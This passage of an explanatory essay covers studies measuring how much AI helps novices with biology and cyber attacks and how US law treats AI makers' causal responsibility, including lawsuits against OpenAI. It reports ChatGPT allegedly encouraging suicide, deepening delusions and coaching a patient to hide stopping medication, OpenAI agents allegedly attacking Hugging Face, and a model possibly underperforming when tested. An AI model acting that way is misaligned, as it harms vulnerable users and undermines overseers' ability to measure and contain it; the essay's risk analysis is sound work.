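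In this example, AI can't improve the information stages, but it could make each practical stage up to 20 times as likely to succeed. Tests of knowledge therefore can't measure most of the possible increase. Multiplying the probabilities of the stages can make an attack look harder than it is, because an attacker may have several ways to complete a stage. With three independent ways, each with a 5% chance of working, the attacker would complete the stage about 14% of the time.

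### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

By early 2025, AI systems were beating biology experts on written tests. OpenAI's o3, for example, outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). It was unclear whether this ability would help someone with little laboratory experience.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 novices. The participants spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five laboratory tasks that model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results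 didn't know which group each participant was in.

The preregistered main endpoint was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five people without AI (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The interval around this result is too wide to conclude that AI didn't help, though the result is sometimes read that way. It is consistent with AI reducing the completion rate by three-quarters and with AI multiplying it by 2.6. The trial is therefore good evidence against a fivefold increase, but it can't rule out a doubling. If two more people with AI had finished, their group would have had the higher completion rate, at 7.8%.

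The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the observed rates, they calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 (a rise from 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3 (a rise to about 17%).

Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical such task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the team's own summary, describes this sort of evidence as a positive trend. That seems fair, but the researchers chose the analysis after the trial, so another trial would have to confirm the trend.

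A large improvement in laboratory skill might raise the risk of an outbreak by a much smaller factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. An attacker needs more than laboratory skill, and some human-caused outbreaks could be accidents that have nothing to do with AI.

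### Computer-based tasks and newer models

AI made a much bigger difference on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices who used mid-2025 models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices who had only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. These tasks tested knowledge, reasoning and programming rather than practical skill, so the result doesn't contradict the laboratory trial. The study was small, with 10 participants who had no science background and did many tasks each, and 47 who had one and typically did a single task.

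The models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. The novices were apparently not getting all the help available, so uplift could increase as people learn to use AI better, even if the models do not improve.

As of October 2026, no laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published. The nearest evidence is from Anthropic's own trials, which Anterola and colleagues summarise. Participants' protocols scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5, both released in 2025. Anthropic then judged Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, to be slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues caution that these trials were small and lacked published confidence intervals, so the differences could be due to chance. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and perform worse.

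In cybersecurity, researchers have tested 2026 models without a human user. In one test, the model must take over a simulated company network, which requires 32 steps. No model released before 2026 had completed it, but GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the true success rate. For 2 successes in 10, Anterola and colleagues put the range at about 3% to 56%. These tests also don't measure uplift, because they don't compare people with and without AI. But they suggest that an attacker's own skill will matter less, because if a model can complete every step alone, a person only has to start it.

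### A model of cyber risk

Cyberattacks are common enough for researchers to estimate a baseline from real crimes. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used such data to estimate how much AI adds to the annual losses from different kinds of attack. They published the model in December 2025 and built it in four steps:

1. They chose nine scenarios, ranging from amateurs who send deceptive emails to governments that spy on other countries. Each has a type of attacker, a type of target and a method.
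2. For each scenario, they estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success, all without useful help from AI. Their sources included threat reports and case studies, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline.
3. Experts, or AI models imitating experts, estimated how these figures would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve certain tasks. The tasks came from two cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.
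4. The researchers combined the estimates in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of quantities in which arrows show what each one depends on.

In this network, arrows run from the AI system's benchmark scores to the number of attackers, the steps of the attack and the other factors, and from those factors to the total loss. A computer picks a value for each factor from the range one expert gave, calculates the loss, and repeats this many times using different experts' ranges. This gives a range of possible losses for any chosen level of AI capability.

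With the AI systems available in late 2025, the expected loss was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for amateurs sending deceptive emails. No single factor explained the added losses across all the scenarios, and AI did not clearly help skilled attackers more than unskilled ones, or the reverse.

The expected loss fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. It also fell because of a flaw in the estimates. The baseline ranges often included a small chance of a very large value, and the simulated experts tended to give narrower ranges that left it out.

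If an attack usually costs $1 million but has a 10% chance of costing $100 million, its average cost is $10.9 million. Someone who thinks AI doubles the usual cost but forgets the rare disaster will estimate an average of $2 million with AI, which makes AI appear to reduce the risk by more than 80%.

The model also doesn't fully separate initiation from promotion. Murray and colleagues' measure of "volume uplift" multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each one makes, so it combines new attackers with existing ones who attack more often. They estimate the two factors separately, which helps, but a new attacker in one scenario may be a criminal who has switched from another kind of attack. The method works worst for attacks that don't happen at all without AI, because the baseline is zero and no multiple of zero can describe the increase.

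The results show what could happen if every attacker in a scenario made full use of AI, no safeguard stopped them, and defenders didn't respond. They aren't forecasts, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

### How far to trust the estimates

Human experts estimated the effects of AI in only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine gave estimates separately, discussed their disagreements and revised their figures. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

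In the scenario that both groups assessed, Claude's probability estimates were on average within 6% of the human ones, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times Claude's. If the same gap exists in the other scenarios, the model's risk estimates may be much lower than those human experts would have given.

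The two groups could agree and both be wrong. Hong and colleagues report that, for the laboratory trial, experts and skilled forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, which implied that AI would more than double the chance of finishing. Both predictions were well above the actual rates.

Anterola and colleagues later borrowed some of the cyber model's probabilities as placeholders for a different kind of attack, but they didn't check them against real incidents, so their use of the model doesn't validate it. They also estimated that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview could add about $68 billion a year to cybercrime losses. That estimate uses a baseline of $500 billion, but the baseline could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, which alone would move the result between about $14 billion and $136 billion. The other inputs are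 largely their own assumptions, and the estimate leaves out any help that AI gives to defenders.

A proper validation would compare the predictions for each scenario, not just the total loss, with the attacks that followed. Anterola and colleagues' baseline for stolen passwords has 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 lost per success, which comes to $80 billion. Twice as many attempts at half the success rate would give the same loss. They also chose their baseline figures to add up to $500 billion, so matching that total wouldn't confirm the individual figures.

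### What trials with two groups leave out

Trials could replace some of these assumptions with measurements, but a trial comparing people with and without AI mainly measures their chance of success. Researchers choose the goal and pay participants to pursue it, so everyone makes an attempt. The trial therefore can't show how many people would try only because AI made the task look possible. If AI doubled the number of attackers without changing their success rate, harm would double, but the trial would find no effect.

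Researchers could measure part of this safely by letting both groups choose from a list of harmless tasks, with larger prizes for harder ones, and counting how many people in each group attempt the hard tasks. This would show whether AI makes people more ambitious, but not whether it makes anyone want to cause harm, which is another way it could create attackers.

These trials also tend to hold other important factors constant. Hong and colleagues gave both groups a fully equipped laboratory to isolate the effect of AI on practical skill, so their trial didn't test whether AI helps people obtain equipment, or how much it helps someone with poor equipment. All the participants were also novices. The researchers suggest that experts may benefit more from AI because they know which questions to ask and can recognise a wrong answer.

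Hong and colleagues checked whether AI helped some participants more than others, such as those with more biology experience. They found no clear differences, but they could check only one of the five tasks because too few people succeeded at the others. Comparing novices who have different amounts of experience is also a poor substitute for comparing novices with trained people.

The measured effect also depends on the comparison group. Hong and colleagues compared AI with the internet alone, so their result can't show how much a new model adds for someone who already uses an older one.

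### Testing AI together with a second factor

To find out whether AI and another factor amplify each other, researchers need four groups. Suppose they build a practice network that belongs to nobody else, and ask volunteers to find a flaw that they have hidden in it. They randomly assign each volunteer to have AI or not, and to take a week-long security course or not. The results might look like this:

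| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Without the course | 4% | 6% |
| With the course | 10% | 30% |

AI adds 2 percentage points for people who haven't taken the course and 20 for people who have, so the joint excess is 30 − 10 − 6 + 4 = 18 points. A trial with only untrained volunteers would have found almost no uplift and badly misled anyone worried about trained attackers.

Everyone in this trial is assigned the same goal, so the joint excess measures how AI interacts with a second enabler, not with a person's intention. The second enabler could also be better equipment or another software tool. If AI and a tool each do little alone but a lot together, testing every new product separately will miss the danger.

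But such a trial needs many more people. With 100 volunteers in each group, the 95% interval for the joint excess in this example would run from about 6 to 30 points. With 38 in each group, or about as many people in total as Hong and colleagues had, it would run from about −2 to 38. The smaller trial couldn't rule out that the effects of AI and the course just add together, even though their combined effect is large.

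A rough calculation shows why. If success rates are similar in all groups, the variance of each group's rate is some number v divided by the number of people in the group. With N people in total:

- The difference between two groups of N/2 has a variance of 2 × v/(N/2), or 4v/N.
- The joint excess from four groups of N/4 has a variance of 4 × v/(N/4), or 16v/N.

Estimating the joint excess with the same precision therefore takes about four times as many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 18-point excess in the example, researchers would need about 96 people per group. If the last rate were 17% instead of 30%, the excess would be 5 points, and they would need about 1,000 people per group.

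The difficulty of the task also affects whether a joint effect can be detected. If almost everyone fails, as in the laboratory trial, there are too few successes to compare. If the task is too easy, success rates are already too close to 100% to show a joint effect. Suppose 60% succeed with neither factor, 80% with either one and 95% with both. The joint excess is −5 points, but that may be only because success rates can't exceed 100%. A small pilot study could help researchers find a task of medium difficulty. They could also score how far each person gets, which uses more information than counting only those who finish.

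Researchers can also save money by having each person do several tasks, some with AI and some without, as Zhang and colleagues did with their 10 participants from non-science backgrounds. But people may remember what they learned from AI when they do the next task without it, which would make the uplift look smaller than it is.

### What incident records would need to include

Trials can't measure how many people attack or how much damage they do, so those figures have to come from real incidents, which are poorly recorded. Murray and colleagues point out that attackers reveal little, and mostly about their successes, while victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Victims also can't report attacks they never noticed.

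If we know only that successful attacks rose from 2 to 6 a year, we can't tell what changed. There may have been 300 attempts at the old success rate of 2%, 100 attempts at 6%, or 150 at 4%. The first would be a reason to find out why so many more people are attacking, and the second a reason to look for weaknesses in defences. To tell which happened, investigators would need to record several things that are often missing.

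| Information | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Failed and abandoned attempts | Whether attackers try more often or succeed more often |
| The attacker's earlier attempts, and when he formed the plan | Whether AI created a new attacker or helped an existing one |
| The AI systems he used, and for which steps | Whether AI played any part in the attack |
| His skills, equipment and other tools | Whether AI works mainly in combination with something else |
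| Losses and recovery costs | Whether each successful attack does more damage |

Even complete records of AI use wouldn't show what AI caused. Half of all attackers might use AI simply because half of all people do. Investigators would have to compare attackers who used AI with similar ones who didn't, and check whether attacks rose after a more capable model became available. They would also have to allow for better detection. If security teams used to notice half of all attempts and now notice three-quarters, recorded attempts will rise by 50% even if the actual number stays the same.

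There may never be enough biological attacks to compare. Anterola and colleagues describe the modern rate of successful sophisticated attacks as effectively zero, so nobody can check an estimate of AI's effect against the record. If AI doubled the rate from one attack every 50 years to one every 25, a decade with no attacks would still be likely, with its probability falling only from about 82% to 67%.

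AI companies' conversation logs could provide earlier evidence, because people may ask for help with an attack long before they carry one out. The logs could show whether users arrived with a plan or developed one during the conversation, and whether they came back after a refusal. But the logs can't show how many of those users would have attacked anyone.

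## What statutes and courts require of an enabler

Lawmakers and courts have to decide what an enabler owes before most of this evidence exists, and they have not settled on one view of responsibility. Under new AI laws, the test is whether a model would contribute to a catastrophe, which is close to the full-cause view. Courts awarding compensation usually ask what difference the defendant made. When a company only supplied something that criminals misused, American courts tend to hold only the criminals responsible.

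### The risks California tells developers to assess

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to companies that train AI models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a company's work on a model "will materially contribute to" a disaster. The disaster has to be a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have done at least one of these things:

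- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them, with no meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

*Material contribution* is an older legal standard, met when a factor contributed more than trivially to a harm, even if it wasn't the only or main cause. In *Bonnington Castings v. Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker had a lung disease from breathing silica dust. Most of the dust came from a source his employer couldn't have controlled, and the rest came from badly maintained equipment. The House of Lords held the employer liable because the dust from the badly maintained equipment had made more than a negligible contribution. SB 53's definitions don't include the phrase, so California courts would have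 to decide how closely to follow cases like this one.

Under this standard, a pure promoter can count. A model that gives a terrorist expert help still contributes to the deaths, even if he already wanted to release a pathogen. But the law excludes cyberattacks that a human oversees, so if the man with the grudge directs an AI system step by step through his former employer's network, the attack falls outside the definition however much it costs. Psychosis in chatbot users also falls outside it, because it harms people one at a time.

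### A baseline written into the law

SB 53 excludes the risk from information that a model outputs if the public can already get that information in "a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". (A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data.) The baseline is therefore what people can find without such models, and it can change, for example when a new textbook makes some of a model's answers public knowledge. A developer can't leave dangerous information out of its assessment just because a competitor's foundation model gives the same answer.

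Summaries of the law can omit this point. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* describes the exclusion as covering information accessible "from another source", which would include a rival's chatbot.

The exclusion has two weaknesses. If someone posts a model's answer on a website, the website is arguably a source other than a foundation model, so AI output could slowly become part of the baseline. The exclusion also covers only information that exists elsewhere in a similar form. When a model works out why a particular person's experiment failed, its answer depends on what that person did, so similar information is unlikely to exist elsewhere. The laboratory trial of novices suggests that practical skill is the harder obstacle, so this kind of help may matter more than facts.

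Another exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. This mostly repeats the definition, but it makes clear that a model doesn't count merely because it was part of a harmful program. If an attack program uses a scanner to find flaws and an AI model only to translate the ransom note, the model's contribution is probably trivial. If the model chooses the targets and plans the attack, it counts, even though the attack also needed the scanner. Unlike the Shapley value, this test doesn't automatically reduce a product's share of the harm each time someone lists another component.

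### How the wording changed

SB 53 replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Gluck describes the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025, but the governor signed an amended version that December.

| Bill or law | Required link between model and harm | Special rule when a person carries out the harm |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Caused or materially enabled" | None |
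| RAISE Act, as first passed | "Caused or materially enabled" | The developer's activities must be a substantial factor, the person's conduct must be a foreseeable "probable consequence" of them, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm |
| SB 53 | "Materially contribute" | None |
| RAISE Act, as signed | The same as SB 53 | None |

"Contribute" seems broader than "enable". Software that finds a flaw months before the attacker would have found it himself has contributed to the attack. Whether the software enabled the attack is less clear, because the attacker could have carried it out anyway.

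The special rule in the first RAISE Act was a compromise with the view that responsibility stays with whoever starts the harm. Its "probable consequence" condition could have excluded many of the risks the law was meant to address. If releasing a model creates a 1 in 200 chance each year that someone will use it to kill hundreds of people, that risk is foreseeable and serious, but the killing is not a probable consequence in the ordinary sense. Courts might have avoided this result, since they sometimes use "probable" to mean foreseeable, but the amended law doesn't depend on that reading.

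Lawmakers broadened the causal test but lightened the duties attached to it. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final laws contain no such ban. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), calls SB 53 "very light-touch" and notes that it sets no particular standard for what companies disclose. So a company can probably keep a provision that lets it lower its safeguards when a rival does, as long as it publishes the provision and follows its own framework.

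### Assessing a risk and paying for a harm

These laws require companies to assess and report risks. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its assessments. It must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York generally allows 72 hours to report an incident.

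A critical safety incident includes harm resulting from a catastrophic risk. A company may therefore have to judge, within days of discovering a disaster, whether its model materially contributed to it, although a court could take years to decide the same question.

The penalties do not depend on whether the breach hurt anyone. In California, a more severe breach can bring a larger penalty, up to $1 million per violation. New York allows up to $3 million for repeat violations. A company can follow these laws and still release a model that contributes to a disaster. According to Gluck, the RAISE Act gives private individuals no right to sue. People who want compensation have to rely on ordinary tort law.

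A company's published risk assessments might still help people who sue it. If an assessment described a danger, the company would struggle to argue later that the danger was unforeseeable. This gives companies a reason to assess risks narrowly, although SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

### Cause in an ordinary lawsuit

A person who sues for an injury usually has to prove that the defendant's wrongful conduct was a but-for cause of it. The standard of proof is "more likely than not", meaning a probability above 50%. This all-or-nothing rule can produce totals that match none of the views described earlier.

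In the invented example, the promoter raises the risk from 20 to 100, so the probability of causation is at least 80%. If the supplier was at fault and the only evidence was statistical, all 100 injured people could win, including the 20 who would have been injured anyway. If the promoter instead raised the risk only from 20 to 36, and never protected anyone, the probability would be 16/36, or about 44%. All 36 would lose, and the supplier would pay nothing for the 16 injuries it added. Better evidence about individuals, such as chat logs, could separate some of these people from the rest.

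The but-for test also fails when two factors were each enough to cause the harm. Many courts then ask whether the defendant's conduct was a *substantial factor*. California's standard jury instruction defines this as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, and that was more than remote or trivial. This resembles material contribution, except that the instruction also says conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. Judges leave that part out when several causes were each sufficient. So in most California cases "substantial factor" includes the but-for test, and it is unclear whether SB 53's "materially contribute" does too.

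### Existing weaknesses and existing illnesses

A defendant is responsible for the full harm to a victim, even if an existing weakness made that harm worse. In *Vosburg v. Putney* (1891), an 11-year-old Wisconsin boy lightly kicked a classmate's shin. The classmate already had an injury to that leg, and the kick led to an infection that left him unable to use it. A healthy boy would hardly have noticed the kick, but the court held the kicker responsible for the whole injury, even though the existing weakness was an initiator.

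If the victim's condition was already causing losses or would have caused them later, the defendant owes compensation only for the *aggravation*, the amount by which the wrong made things worse. In *Athey v. Leonati* (1996), the Supreme Court of Canada described this as a "crumbling skull" case, in which the defendant doesn't have to put the victim in a better position than before. The court distinguished it from a "thin skull" case, in which the victim was fragile but stable and the defendant pays for the full loss.

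Suppose a man with a worn spine earns $50,000 a year and plans to work for another 20 years. A careless driver hits his car, and the man can never work again. He loses $1 million in earnings, ignoring pay rises and interest. How much the driver owes depends on whether, and when, the man's spine would have stopped him from working without the crash.

| The spine without the crash | Earnings lost anyway | The driver owes |
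|---|---|---|
| Worn, but would have lasted 20 years | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Certain to end his career after 12 years | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| An even chance of ending his career after 12 years | $200,000 on average | $800,000 |

The last row follows *Athey*, which allows a reduction for a measurable risk that the condition would have caused a loss later.

The first row gives the same result as the full-cause view, because the driver pays for everything even though the injury also needed the worn spine. The other rows follow the added-harm view. None of them divides the loss by how much the spine and the crash each contributed, so these rules avoid most of the difficulty of assigning shares. They instead require a prediction of what would have happened without the crash, which may be no easier to make.

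If doctors agree that the spine would have failed one day but can't say when, the man's damages depend on who has to prove how much the crash added. If he has to prove it, he may receive very little. Colorado's highest court instead held in *Newbury v. Vogel* (1963) that a defendant pays for the whole disability if nobody can tell how much of it came from the earlier condition. With the same medical evidence, the man could receive almost nothing in one court and $1 million in another.

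When several wrongdoers have caused the harm, the second edition of the *Restatement of Torts* requires any defendant who wants to pay less to prove that the harm can be divided. It is fair that a wrongdoer, rather than the victim, bears the uncertainty. This argument is weaker when the defendant wants to pay less because an illness that nobody caused contributed to the harm, but it still has some force, since the victim did nothing wrong.

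### What the suits against OpenAI say about the user

Courts are starting to face these questions about chatbots. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) brought together 12 California lawsuits against OpenAI, and lawyers expect newer ones to join them. In the memorandum asking for coordination, the plaintiffs' lawyers wrote that chatbots risk worsening existing mental health problems or contributing to new ones. Claiming both lets them avoid taking a side in the scientific dispute over whether chatbots start psychosis or worsen it. No court has tested the allegations below at trial.

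The best-known of these suits concerns Adam Raine, who was 16 when he died by suicide in 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT isolated him from his family when he told it about his mental health difficulties, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Their account implies that he was already in distress. If he would have lived without the chatbot's replies, that distress doesn't reduce what OpenAI would owe, because a defendant must take the victim as it finds him. But it gives the company more room to argue that he might have died anyway.

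Mathias Habib, by contrast, was healthy and had no history of mental health problems, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family. He died by suicide in April 2026, at age 15. The family's complaint alleges that months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering. The family also says that police investigators named these conversations as a contributing factor (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026).

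If the pleaded history is right, he had no earlier illness that could account for part of the harm. OpenAI might look for a hidden vulnerability, which researchers know is easy to find after the event. But a hidden vulnerability would help the company only if it would have led to his death without ChatGPT. Whether a chatbot started an illness or brought out a latent one therefore matters less in court than in medicine.

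In another case, reported in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a California man with bipolar disorder alleges that he shared intense delusions with ChatGPT, and that it drove him deeper into them and encouraged him to attempt suicide. He is claiming that the chatbot aggravated an existing condition. If such a man would have spent two weeks in hospital that year anyway and instead spent eight, the company would be liable for the other six.

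A known illness can lower the damages but make the rest of a case easier to prove, because a user who describes delusions to a chatbot gives its maker a chance to notice the danger. If the user was healthy, the company can say it had no warning. The Habibs counter that their son brought up suicide directly with ChatGPT 23 days before he died, and that the company alerted nobody.

### A death after stopping medication

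The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer who had had epilepsy since she was 14, sued OpenAI on 27 October 2026 over her death in February. They allege that ChatGPT planned, without a doctor's approval, her withdrawal from the medicine that controlled her seizures, and encouraged her to hide this from her doctors (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*). According to the complaint, the medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

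Here the initiator is a diagnosed illness, and ChatGPT allegedly helped to remove the protection against it. But-for causation requires both that she would have kept taking the medicine if ChatGPT had refused to help and that she would have lived if she had kept taking it. She might have stopped anyway, since IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* reports that she feared the medicine was affecting her speech and concentration in job interviews. She might also have died on the medicine, since this kind of death happens to people who take it too. The low level of the drug in her body, reported in the complaint, supports the claim that she had cut back but doesn't prove that cutting back killed her.

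Cases with two uncertain causal links are hard to win. Suppose that in a similar case there is a 70% chance that a refusal would have kept the patient on her medicine, and a 70% chance that the medicine would then have kept her alive. Each link is more likely than not, but the chance that both hold is only 49%.

A jury would also have to decide what ChatGPT should have done instead. The family argues that OpenAI should have made prescription advice off-limits, as it did with copying copyrighted text. The answer matters because she would probably have been more likely to continue if ChatGPT had urged her to see her neurologist than if it had refused to answer. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking. It said that ChatGPT should not replace medical care and that she had used a model it has since withdrawn.

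### The misuse defence

OpenAI responded to the Raine suit in November 2025 by blaming misuse of the platform (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). In the filing, quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI questions whether anything can be called a cause of the death, then says that Adam Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" caused it "in whole or in part". OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had tried to get around its safeguards.

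Arguing that misuse caused a harm "in whole" is a different defence from arguing that it did so "in part". In California, misuse defeats a product liability claim completely only if it was so extraordinary that the company couldn't reasonably have foreseen it, and so should count as the sole cause of the harm. It doesn't seem extraordinary for distressed teenagers to talk to a chatbot about their distress. Evading safeguards is less ordinary, but a company that builds safeguards presumably expects some people to try to evade them.

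The partial defence reduces an injured user's damages by the user's share of the fault. If a jury finds the user 30% at fault for a $1 million loss, the user recovers $700,000. California voters also adopted a rule in 1986 for cases with several wrongdoers. Each wrongdoer pays only its own percentage of the damages for losses such as suffering. For financial losses, each may have to pay the full amount if the others can't, which is close to full joint causation.

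In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that when a defendant was merely negligent, a suicide breaks the causal link if the person could still control the impulse. The Habibs' claim that their son was healthy beforehand helps them on causation, but under *Tate* they might also need to show that he had lost that control by the night he died. Their lawyers may argue that the rule doesn't apply to a product liability claim or a claim that the company deliberately encouraged suicide.

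### Rulings and state lawsuits by December 2026

No court appears to have decided whether a chatbot caused a user's death or illness. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of a suit over a teenager's suicide continue against Google and Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot app Character.AI. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) called the ruling the first of its kind. The judge was deciding whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true. The companies agreed to settle the case in January 2026, so no jury will decide what caused the death.

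In April 2026 another federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the ruling concerned overlap with state court cases, not causation.

State governments have mostly chosen claims that avoid the hardest causal questions. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately in their own courts, after Florida sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, say the main charge in the eight suits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. In this kind of case, a state usually has to show that the company misled consumers, not that ChatGPT made a particular person ill. The suits describe suicides and delusions mainly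 as evidence that ChatGPT was less safe than OpenAI claimed.

California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which did not begin with a user's intention or illness. According to TV3's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*, a Lithuanian news report, the complaint accuses the company of testing experimental systems without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. A spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that all the major AI laboratories face. This is the competitor baseline again, and it is a poor answer here because other companies' failures wouldn't have caused this attack if OpenAI's agents had stayed contained.

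### When a product is available to wrongdoers

OpenAI has a stronger argument when a user attacks somebody else. In October 2026 it asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It has also said that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

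Two unanimous US Supreme Court decisions show how much a plaintiff needs to hold a company liable for helping a criminal. *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an Islamic State attack that killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. A victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a law against aiding and abetting terrorism. The family said the companies knew the group recruited and raised money on their platforms, recommended its posts through their algorithms, and did too little to remove it.

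The Court accepted these allegations for the sake of argument and still rejected the claim. Aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in someone else's wrong. The companies gave the Islamic State the same service as everyone else, their algorithms treated its posts like any others, and nothing connected them closely to this attack. The Court left room for liability if a company offers its service in an unusual way, or sells something so dangerous that supplying it to terrorists would amount to helping them.

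A 2005 law restricts lawsuits against gun makers but has an exception for makers that knowingly break the law. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico tried to use that exception by arguing that American gun makers had aided the traffickers who arm its drug cartels. It said the makers knew that some dealers sold to traffickers, kept supplying those dealers and designed some guns to appeal to the cartels. The Court found that Mexico hadn't identified particular crimes that the makers had helped with, and that failing to police dealers more strictly suggested indifference rather than assistance.

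Under both decisions, the software company in the earlier example isn't liable for aiding and abetting merely because it knows that some of its customers are intruders, without knowing which ones. But most of the claims against OpenAI are for negligence or defective products, which don't require proof that the company knowingly took part in anyone's wrongdoing. *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* therefore don't decide those claims, although OpenAI can use the same reasoning to argue that it had no duty to strangers.

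A chatbot also differs from the platforms in *Taamneh* because it writes a new answer for each user. If a user describes a planned attack and the chatbot helps, the help is specific to that crime in a way that recommending a video to millions of people isn't. The company's knowledge is harder to establish, because courts haven't settled whether a company knows what a message said if its model processed the message but no employee read it.

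Knowledge would be easier to prove if employees had seen the warning signs. The Canadian province of British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass shooting at a school, and TV3 reports that it accuses the company of failing to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT. If the province can prove that employees knew of a specific threat, OpenAI will look more like a salesman who heard the buyer's plan than a company that sold software to a stranger.
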